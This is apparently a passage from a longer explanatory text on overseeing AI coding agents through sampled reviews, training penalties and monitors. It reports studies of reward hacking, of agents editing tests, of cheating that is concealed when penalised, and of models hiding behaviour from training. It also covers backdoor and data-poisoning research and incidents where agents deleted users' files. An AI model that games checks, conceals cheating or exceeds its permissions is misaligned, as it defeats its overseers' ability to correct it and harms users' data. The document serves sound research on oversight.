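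Signatures can also protect confidential data. Suppose a company claims that a drug molecule designed by an AI has passed a toxicity test. A buyer could repeat the test only with a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that with an ordinary oracle, no protocol, not even a debate, can keep such data private for every computation. They also prove that a protocol can do this if the testing laboratory signs its results.

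The drawback is that the oracle must answer every question at least once. A database or a laboratory instrument can easily do this, but a human oracle would have to judge all million complaints, which is the work the overseers were trying to avoid. Someone also has to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

Signatures would work best against coding agents' false claims to have run tests, which are one of the most common complaints about these agents. If the company's test server signed each result, an agent could not report a pass that the server had not issued. But if the tests don't cover a planted flaw, the server will sign a genuine pass for the flawed program.

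## What a model learns when only some outputs are checked

Reviews can change a model as well as measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, reviewers or graders score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the coding agent's developer trains it this way on its daily work. The developer rewards every action except those a reviewer marks as bad, which it penalizes.

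### Behaviour that nobody penalises

If the agent never takes a certain bad action during training, or takes it only in episodes that nobody reviews, the action is never penalised, so training does not correct it. When reviewers sometimes catch the action, the average correction is proportional to how often they catch it. A fault that occurs in one action in a million gets a ten-thousandth of the correction that an equally serious fault gets when it occurs in one action in 100.

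Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each training episode, reviewers examine a share *q* of episodes, and they recognise a share *d* of the bad ones they examine. The first penalty then comes after 1/(*pqd*) episodes on average. For a one-in-a-million behaviour:

| Episodes reviewed | Bad ones recognised | Average wait for the first penalty | Episodes for a 95 per cent chance of one |
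|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 per cent | All | 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 per cent | Half | 200 million | 600 million |

One penalty usually changes a model only slightly, so correcting the behaviour would take longer still. Some training runs are far shorter than this. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,000 puzzles in five passes. Even with ten attempts at each puzzle on each pass, a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would have only an 18 per cent chance of appearing.

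Training can still remove a behaviour indirectly, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. Penalties for copying passwords into log files may also stop an agent from copying them into emails, but developers cannot count on this. A model might even prevent training from changing a behaviour by not trying it during training. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), models that researchers had fine-tuned to avoid exploring a behaviour resisted reinforcement learning, although monitors caught them.

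### The inspection argument

Police forces and tax offices can't check everything either, and economists have a standard account of why partial checks still work on people. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time another way. If *g* is the gain from cheating and *F* the penalty, cheating does not pay when

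*q* · *d* · *F* > *g*.

Suppose the coding agent cannot fix a bug. An honest report of failure scores 0 points and a false report of success scores 1. Reviewers examine 1 per cent of reports and recognise 90 per cent of the false ones they examine, so they catch a false report with probability 0.009. The expected score for a false report falls below that for an honest one only if the penalty exceeds about 111 points. If reviewers recognise only half of the false reports they examine, the penalty has to exceed 200 points.

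Reviewers can be much more likely to catch a flaw that persists than a false report that the agent makes once, because they get only one chance to catch the report. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80 per cent of the faults in them. If a control stays faulty, the auditor has a 32 per cent chance of finding the fault in the first year and a 69 per cent chance of finding it within three years.

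Becker also pointed out that inspections cost money and fines cost almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the inspections and doubling the fine deters them just as well, so the cheapest policy is very few inspections and enormous fines. Real offenders seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to how severe the punishment was, which Becker took as a sign that they like risk.

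Inspectors have incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game between a model that solves problems and an auditor that earns a reward for each error it catches and pays a cost for each audit. At the game's equilibrium, ignoring false alarms, the solver cheats with probability

(cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch),

and the auditor checks with probability *g*/*F*. If a catch is worth ten times the cost of an audit, the solver cheats 10 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty for cheating halves the number of audits and leaves the cheating at 10 per cent. The coding agent's overseers avoid this by fixing their number of reviews in advance, but a developer who trains the grader alongside the agent might not.

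Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training as the two models adapted. In one run with a small coding model, the share of problems it answered wrongly fell from 62 to 29 per cent, but stayed at about 60 per cent with fixed rewards. However, the model had learned to decline more problems, and on a second set of problems it solved fewer than a model trained with fixed rewards.

The economic argument applies even if a model never thinks about punishment. Agarwal and colleagues say there is an incentive only where the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. If the model cheats often during training, it earns *g* − *qdF* on average from cheating. Training tends to make cheating rarer when this is less than the model earns from honesty, which is the same inequality as before.

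The analogy fails for rare behaviour. A driver who has read about a speeding fine may slow down without ever having paid one, but a model may not respond to a penalty it has never received. Suppose the agent makes 100 false reports during training, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being reviewed. There is a 37 per cent chance that reviewers examine none of them, in which case all 100 earn a reward and the size of the penalty makes no difference, whether it is 111 points or a million. Becker's policy of rare checks and severe penalties therefore fails in training. A capable model might read about the reviews in its instructions and behave accordingly, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

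### When only the average matters

Rare failures matter less if none of them can do much harm. Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Clumsy code and slightly exaggerated status reports might qualify. Deleting a customer's only copy of a database would not, because retraining the system would not restore the data.

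In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to anticipate difficult inputs, since they can train on the decisions that arise. If the work changes, the agent may do badly for a while, but reviewers will mark the new mistakes and further training will reduce them. By assumption, the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm.

Christiano makes this precise for a system that takes *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let *k* be the number of decisions that pass before training takes account of a given one. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, to be at most about

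ρ · *k* · √*T*.

The loss per decision is then ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, if *k* is 100, the average loss is at most a tenth of ρ after a million decisions and a hundredth after 100 million. If retraining lags 10,000 decisions behind, the bound is uninformative for the first 100 million decisions.

Reviewing a random 1 per cent of decisions is enough in principle. If the developer counts each verdict 100 times, the training signal equals, on average, the signal from reviewing everything, but it is noisier, so training takes longer. Mathematicians have proved the √*T* bound only for convex problems, a simpler class that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for neural networks when they are compared with the best model that training could realistically find.

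The argument also depends on reviews being accurate. Christiano warns that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Random errors by reviewers average out over time, but if reviewers consistently approve something harmful, more training makes it more common.

### Learning to pass the check

Suppose that of every 100 attempts an agent makes at a hard task, 1 works, 2 fail but convince the reviewer, and 97 are obviously broken. Training rewards the 3 that the reviewer approves. If training eliminates the broken attempts and keeps the others in the same proportions, the approval rate will rise from 3 to 100 per cent, but only a third of the approved work will be good. That share may be even lower if convincing failures are easier to produce than good work.

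The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the checked score follows true quality early in training and later diverges from it. To detect this, developers need a second measure that is not used in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests watching for a checked score that rises while independently assessed performance falls, but notes that a model may also cheat from the start.

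Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which both measures are exact. A model must combine numbers to reach a target value, and a small test program checks the result. The model can edit both the puzzle and the test, so it can pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept any answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on the test results. The other six mostly got better at the puzzles, presumably because they rarely or never tried a cheat that passed.

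The researchers then repeated the training, but first gave the models about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2 per cent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. Several models that had previously been honest now cheated. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheats beforehand, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. A review of 300 randomly chosen o4-mini solutions would very probably have exposed the cheating.

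Optimisation can have similar effects without changing a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had one AI model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to raise a flawed score. In one task, the second model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible objections to each link. The grader also read the objections, so honest self-criticism lowered the flawed score. Across three such tasks, optimisation generally increased cheating and lowered the true score. The new instructions often described in plain words how to cheat. Deleting those passages reduced the cheating, and is easier than editing a model's weights.

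*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set that used several features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gaps grew with the size of the program, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close them. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

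Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. That label is too broad because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, a program can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes. An overseer who relies on the visible tests cannot tell reward hacking from ordinary mistakes.

The same pressure can defeat a safety check. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that a model given enough attempts against a safety screen produced harmful training data that passed it.

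### When penalties favour concealment

A developer who notices cheating may respond by penalising it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models what happens if some ways of cheating are harder to detect than others. The penalty in this model is the loss of the reward, which is worth 1. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of open cheating and 20 per cent of concealed cheating, that cheating costs the agent 0.05 in effort, and that concealment costs another 0.05. On a task that the agent cannot solve, the average payoffs are:

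- open cheating: 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05
- concealed cheating: 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70
- giving up: 0

Training therefore replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. The monitor now flags 20 per cent of these tasks, down from 90 per cent, although the agent cheats on all of them. If doing honest work lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, concealed cheating also earns a higher expected reward on any task with more than a 12.5 per cent chance of being unsolvable. On tasks that the agent can confidently solve, the penalty makes it return to honest work.

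Hochberg cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model under this kind of penalty kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent in its written reasoning. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training example, because it fears selecting for concealment. The drawback is that flagged cheating is still rewarded.

In published results from 266 training runs, penalties did more good than one might expect from the model. The penalties applied whenever a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected deception in either of two small models. Hochberg found that 119 runs ended with a low probe score. In 75 of these, the models still passed the visible test at least 10 percentage points more often than the full set of tests, so a low probe score was poor evidence of honesty. Even so, stronger penalties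 went with less apparent cheating. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in only 13 of 90 with the largest one.

Hochberg recommends fixing the test so that cheating earns no reward, and rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 0.70, and reviewers would have to check some of the reports to stop the agent from giving up on solvable tasks. Hochberg also recommends a second monitor that isn't used in training. If it flags much more than the first, the agent may be concealing its cheating, but the developer can infer this only after measuring both monitors' error rates.

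### Adversarial training

When a failure is so rare that training is unlikely to include it, the main remedy is *adversarial training*, in which people or AI systems search for inputs that make the model fail and the developer trains the model on them. If a model fails once in a million episodes, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure. If a red team can construct situations in which the model fails one time in ten, 10,000 episodes will produce about 1,000 failures to penalise.

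The Alignment Research Center describes an automatic version. One process adjusts the mix of inputs so that a detector reports as many catastrophes as possible, while another trains the model so that the detector reports as few as possible. A model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. The search also gets little guidance when catastrophes are so rare that none occur in any trial.

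There is good evidence that training on known failures works. Khalifa and colleagues could catch every cheat on their puzzles by checking whether the model had altered the files. Penalising these cheats brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate below 20 per cent while its true score kept improving. The effect carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the largest penalty cut cheating from 38 to 15 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

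Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a broader success from August 2026, in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit based on long conversations. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and it did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. All ten failures were already measurable, so the result is little evidence about failures nobody has found.

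An earlier Anthropic study, which Hochberg summarises, shows how a correction can be limited to the situations used in training. Some models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. After standard safety training, they behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved when they worked as agents.

Adversarial training can also select for failures that the search misses. Suppose a red team tests a model with misleading error messages, and the developer trains away every failure the team finds. If a later search with similar messages finds no failures, that is only weak evidence that a different kind of trigger wouldn't cause one. To find out whether the training removed more than the known failures, the developer needs a second team that uses different methods and whose findings are kept out of training until the measurement is finished.

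## How rare bad behaviour gets past sampled checks

If the coding agent still has a rare fault after training, its overseers get another chance to find it when they review a random 10,000 of its million actions. If they find nothing wrong, they can conclude that the log contains at most about 300 bad actions. But a deleted database and a badly named variable each count as one bad action. The limit also applies only to the work the overseers sampled from, they can calculate it only after the agent has acted, and it is easy to miscalculate when bad actions occur in bunches. Incident reports from 2025 and 2026 include examples of each problem, and in several cases users noticed the failure before the developer did.

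### A few severe failures

The harm to expect from an agent is

*N* · *p* · *h*,

where *N* is the number of actions, *p* the failure rate and *h* the average harm from one bad action. Two agents can have the same expected harm and very different chances of getting caught:

| | Careless agent | Destructive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions in a million | 10,000 | 1 |
| Cost of each | $100 | $1 million |
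| Total cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average number in a random sample of 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the sample contains at least one | Almost 100% | 1% |

Suppose the overseers estimate the total cost by adding up the damage in their sample and multiplying by 100. Their estimate for the careless agent will usually be within about 10 per cent of the true figure, but for the destructive agent it will be $0 in 99 samples out of 100 and $100 million in the other.

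Heavy use has a similar effect to severe harm. A fault that occurs once in ten million actions has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of a million actions. If customers then run the agent for a billion actions, the fault will occur about 100 times. Dorman and colleagues expect this of language models in general, because so many people use them that events almost impossible to observe in testing will still happen after release.

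OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a recent example. Before releasing it, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks, "though absolute rates remain low". In July 2026 a few users of OpenAI's Codex reported that it had deleted their files. One developer lost almost everything on a Mac, according to Techzine.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access to their computers, with no automatic review and no *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. The agent tried to define a temporary folder using HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said this happened extremely rarely and promised extra safeguards.

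The failure was so rare partly because it usually required several fairly ordinary conditions at once. In a sandboxed test, the same mistake would destroy only disposable files, and a grader that checked whether the finished code worked might not detect it.

The overseers can improve their chances by choosing which actions to review according to how much harm each could do. If 4,000 of the million actions could destroy data outside the project, they can review all of those and draw the other 6,000 reviews at random from the rest. They are then certain to review the destructive agent's one bad action. But because they review fewer of the remaining actions, the limit they can put on bad actions among them rises from 300 to about 500.

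This works only if the overseers can tell which actions are dangerous. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about an earlier version of Codex, describes how the agent sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again when it could not apply an edit. An interruption between the two steps can leave the user without the file, but a reviewer who looked at a completed case would find nothing missing. Backups and sandboxes reduce *h* even when nobody has foreseen the danger or detected the bad action.

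### Failures that arrive together

Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each. Single actions are often hard to understand out of context, so the reviewers might prefer to read whole sessions. Their 10,000 reviews would cover 100 sessions, but if bad actions cluster within sessions, those reviews would provide much less information than reviews of 10,000 actions sampled separately.

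To see how much less, score each action 1 if it is bad and 0 if it isn't, and let σ² be the variance of one score. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two actions from the same session. It is 0 if one bad action makes others no more likely, and 1 if every session is either entirely good or entirely bad. If the reviewers read *m* actions from a session, the variance of the session's total score is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

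*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For independent actions the variance would be *m*σ². Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of reviews by it gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative. The same formula reduced Kohli's nine graders to 2.2. For the coding agent, with ρ = 0.5:

| How the overseers spend 10,000 reviews | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews |
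|---|---|---|
| 1 action from each of 10,000 sessions | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5 actions from each of 2,000 sessions | 3 | 3,333 |
| 20 actions from each of 500 sessions | 10.5 | 952 |
| All 100 actions from each of 100 sessions | 50.5 | 198 |

If each session is either entirely good or entirely bad, 100 clean sessions count as only 100 observations. By the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of sessions could be bad, so the upper limit on bad actions rises from 300 to 30,000.

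Drawing single actions at random from the whole log avoids this problem. The overseers keep their 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of 300 bad actions, whether those actions are scattered across many sessions or fill only three. If they read 100 whole sessions instead, they have only a 3 per cent chance of picking any of those three.

Even a random sample of single actions supports conclusions only about the log it was drawn from. Suppose one session in 20,000 goes wrong from beginning to end. A log of 10,000 sessions has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such session, and in that case the overseers could read every action in the log without discovering the fault. The next month's log might include a bad session, with 100 bad actions in a row.

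Reading a few actions from each of many sessions is a reasonable compromise. If getting to know a session takes as much work as reviewing *c* actions, the most precise estimate for a given amount of work comes from reading about

√(*c* · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

actions per session. With *c* = 20 and ρ = 0.5, that is four or five. Whenever reviewers find a bad action, they should also read the rest of the session, since that is where they are most likely to find more.

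One of Anthropic's failures was confusing to diagnose because the poor replies were clustered among some users. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on August 5, 2025 sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the replies worse. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests usually did too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor replies while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Two more bugs, with different symptoms, appeared on August 25 and 26. Anthropic began to investigate in late August and corrected the routing on September 4.

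Before a release, Anthropic's engineers ran standard tests, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users. Small groups can easily miss failures that are concentrated among a few users. If 1 user in 100 gets nearly all the bad replies, a trial with 50 users has a 61 per cent chance of including none of those users, however many requests each participant sends.

But a larger sample alone would not have been enough. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 80 misrouted ones. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Reviewers might have judged most of the 80 replies acceptable unless they compared them with replies from the right servers. Anthropic has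 since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

### Triggers outside the sample

Some failures depend on a date, a phrase or a setting. Suppose the agent takes its million actions over a year, 20,000 of them in the last week of December, when it prepares the annual accounts and gets 1 action in 10 wrong. A random sample of 10,000 actions from the whole year would include about 200 from that week, about 20 of them wrong. Checks limited to January to November would miss all 2,000 wrong actions, even if they covered every action in those months.

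A pause can also trigger bad behaviour, without the user writing anything unusual, as in a second incident described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning for the model to consult later. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools.

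The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that finishes in ten minutes cannot include an hour's pause, so even 10,000 such tests would have missed this bug. If 5 per cent of real sessions included a long pause, a random sample of about 60 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Reading the code can reveal a trigger that nobody has thought to test. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

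A trigger that somebody has hidden on purpose is much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could build in a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that only the holder of a secret key can set off. With the key, the company could get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank's tests on random applications would still show the classifier to be as accurate as the company promised.

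One of their theorems applies to any classifier that the bank can test but not look inside. The construction relies on digital signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible, and so is finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If a random input had a 1 in 2^128 chance of setting off the backdoor, a billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of doing so.

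Another theorem shows that even if the bank can inspect all the weights and training data, it has no efficient way to tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result covers only a few simple kinds of model, such as random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. The dishonest trainer uses the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

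These theorems mean that no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor if the overseers don't trust whoever trained the model. They don't imply that the coding agent has one, since they concern classifiers and a trainer who sets out to deceive. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several remedies. A trainer could prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, including how it chose random numbers, but this takes a lot of computation. Users could add random noise to each input, which works only if they know roughly how far a triggered input can differ from an ordinary one. A little further training is unreliable because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. For a coding agent, strict permissions are probably more useful, since they limit the damage whatever the trigger is.

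Reviewing samples of the training data can fail too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then asked it for 5,000 lists of numbers, mentioning the name Michael in every request. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 20 times as many lists made under the German instruction, without the ordinary ones, led to German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

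They suggest that the suspicious lists alone don't show whether German goes with Michael or with the task of listing numbers. Training mostly links German to the task, so it doesn't appear when the model gets a different task. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the German instruction, which leaves Michael as the best predictor of German.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers took examples of a model cheating on tasks under an instruction that encouraged cheating. Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when the examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was clean. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate did not change.

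An auditor who trains a model on a suspicious batch of data and sees no effect therefore cannot conclude that the batch is harmless. The auditor has to test a model trained on all the data together, and even then needs the right prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 mentioned Michael, a test with 10,000 random prompts would have a 49 per cent chance of producing no German. The evidence comes from small models, and clean data was not always needed. A different model learned the behaviour from 100,000 suspicious lists alone. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the suspicious ones, so auditors could start by varying one detail at a time, such as the user's name, in otherwise identical prompts.

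### Reviews that come too late

If the coding agent takes its million actions over 30 days, it averages about 33,000 a day, or one every 2.6 seconds. If a review takes a day, the agent takes about 33,000 more actions before anyone knows the result.

The overseers also have to wait for a bad action to enter the sample. Suppose a new fault makes 1 action in 1,000 bad. If they review 1 per cent of actions, the agent takes 100,000 actions on average, which is three days' work, before they pick out a bad one. A grader that reads everything and recognises 90 per cent of bad actions needs only about 1,100. If the overseers pause the agent as soon as a review confirms the fault, the totals are:

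| Check | Actions before the first bad one is picked out | Actions during its review | Bad actions before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1%, reviewed within a day | 100,000 | 33,000 | 133 |
| Random 1%, reviewed within an hour | 100,000 | 1,400 | 101 |
| Grader on every action, flags reviewed within a day | 1,100 | 33,000 | 34 |
| Grader on every action, flags reviewed within an hour | 1,100 | 1,400 | 2 or 3 |

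Faster reviewing does little to shorten the delay when outputs are sampled at random, because most of the delay comes before the review begins, but it accounts for most of the improvement when a grader is used.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own unreleased models follows a timetable close to the one in the last row of the table. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

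An hour is still too long for some failures. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent in the running example would take three or four actions in those nine seconds. Only a check before the action could have prevented the loss.

Checking every action in advance would make an agent very slow, so developers reserve such checks for actions that could have effects outside a sandbox. In one set of Codex sessions, OpenAI counted 720 such actions that would have needed a user's approval. At two minutes each, the approvals would have taken 24 hours. An automatic reviewer handled them instead and rejected 7. The agent then found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. OpenAI warns that users frustrated by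 frequent approval requests may switch to full access, the setting in which most of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened.

Another remedy is to keep harm reversible for longer than the review takes. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for a week, a reviewer who catches a bad deletion after a day can still restore them. This moves some high-stakes actions into Christiano's low-stakes setting, but it doesn't help with a sent email or a published password.

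### Samples that no longer apply

A sample describes the agent, users and tools of the period it came from. Suppose the overseers find no bad actions in 10,000 reviews, and then the company connects the agent to its payment system. Payments now make up a share *s* of its actions, and the old sample contains none. If the rest of the work stays the same, the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

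(1 − *s*) · 3/*n* + *s*,

because for all the overseers know, every payment could be wrong. If *s* is 1 per cent, the limit rises from 300 bad actions in a million to about 10,300. Reviewing 300 random payments and finding no errors would bring it back down to about 400. The two samples together give at least 90 per cent confidence, since each has a 5 per cent chance of misleading.

A change to a system may look too minor to justify new reviews. In Anthropic's routing failure, a routine adjustment to how requests were spread across servers was followed by a rise in the share of misdirected requests from 0.8 per cent to 16 per cent in the worst hour. An estimate from mid-August would have been too low for that hour by a factor of 20. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to make its answers shorter, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no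 loss of quality. When users complained, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. It removed the line four days after releasing it.

Customers may not know that a model has changed. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the July versions remained in use in Codex under the same name. A customer who pooled reviews by model name could have mixed reviews of two different models. Overseers should therefore record the exact version, standing instructions and tools with every action, so they can tell which old reviews still apply.

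Existing tests can also become inadequate when models take on new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it wrote new tests.

The rarer a new bad behaviour is, the longer continuous sampling takes to catch it. If the overseers sample 1 per cent of 33,000 actions a day, they review about 330. If an update makes 1 action in 100 bad, they will see the first bad one after about seven hours on average. If it makes 1 in 10,000 bad, they will wait about 30 days on average, by which time the developer may have updated the agent again.

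Users can sometimes shorten the wait, because they see far more of a model's work than any reviewer does. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI graders look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction.

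Doubling the share of violations among the reviewed conversations helps, but is still not enough to catch very rare failures. The user in that case had also already lost the data. When a coding agent works unattended overnight, nobody is there to react.
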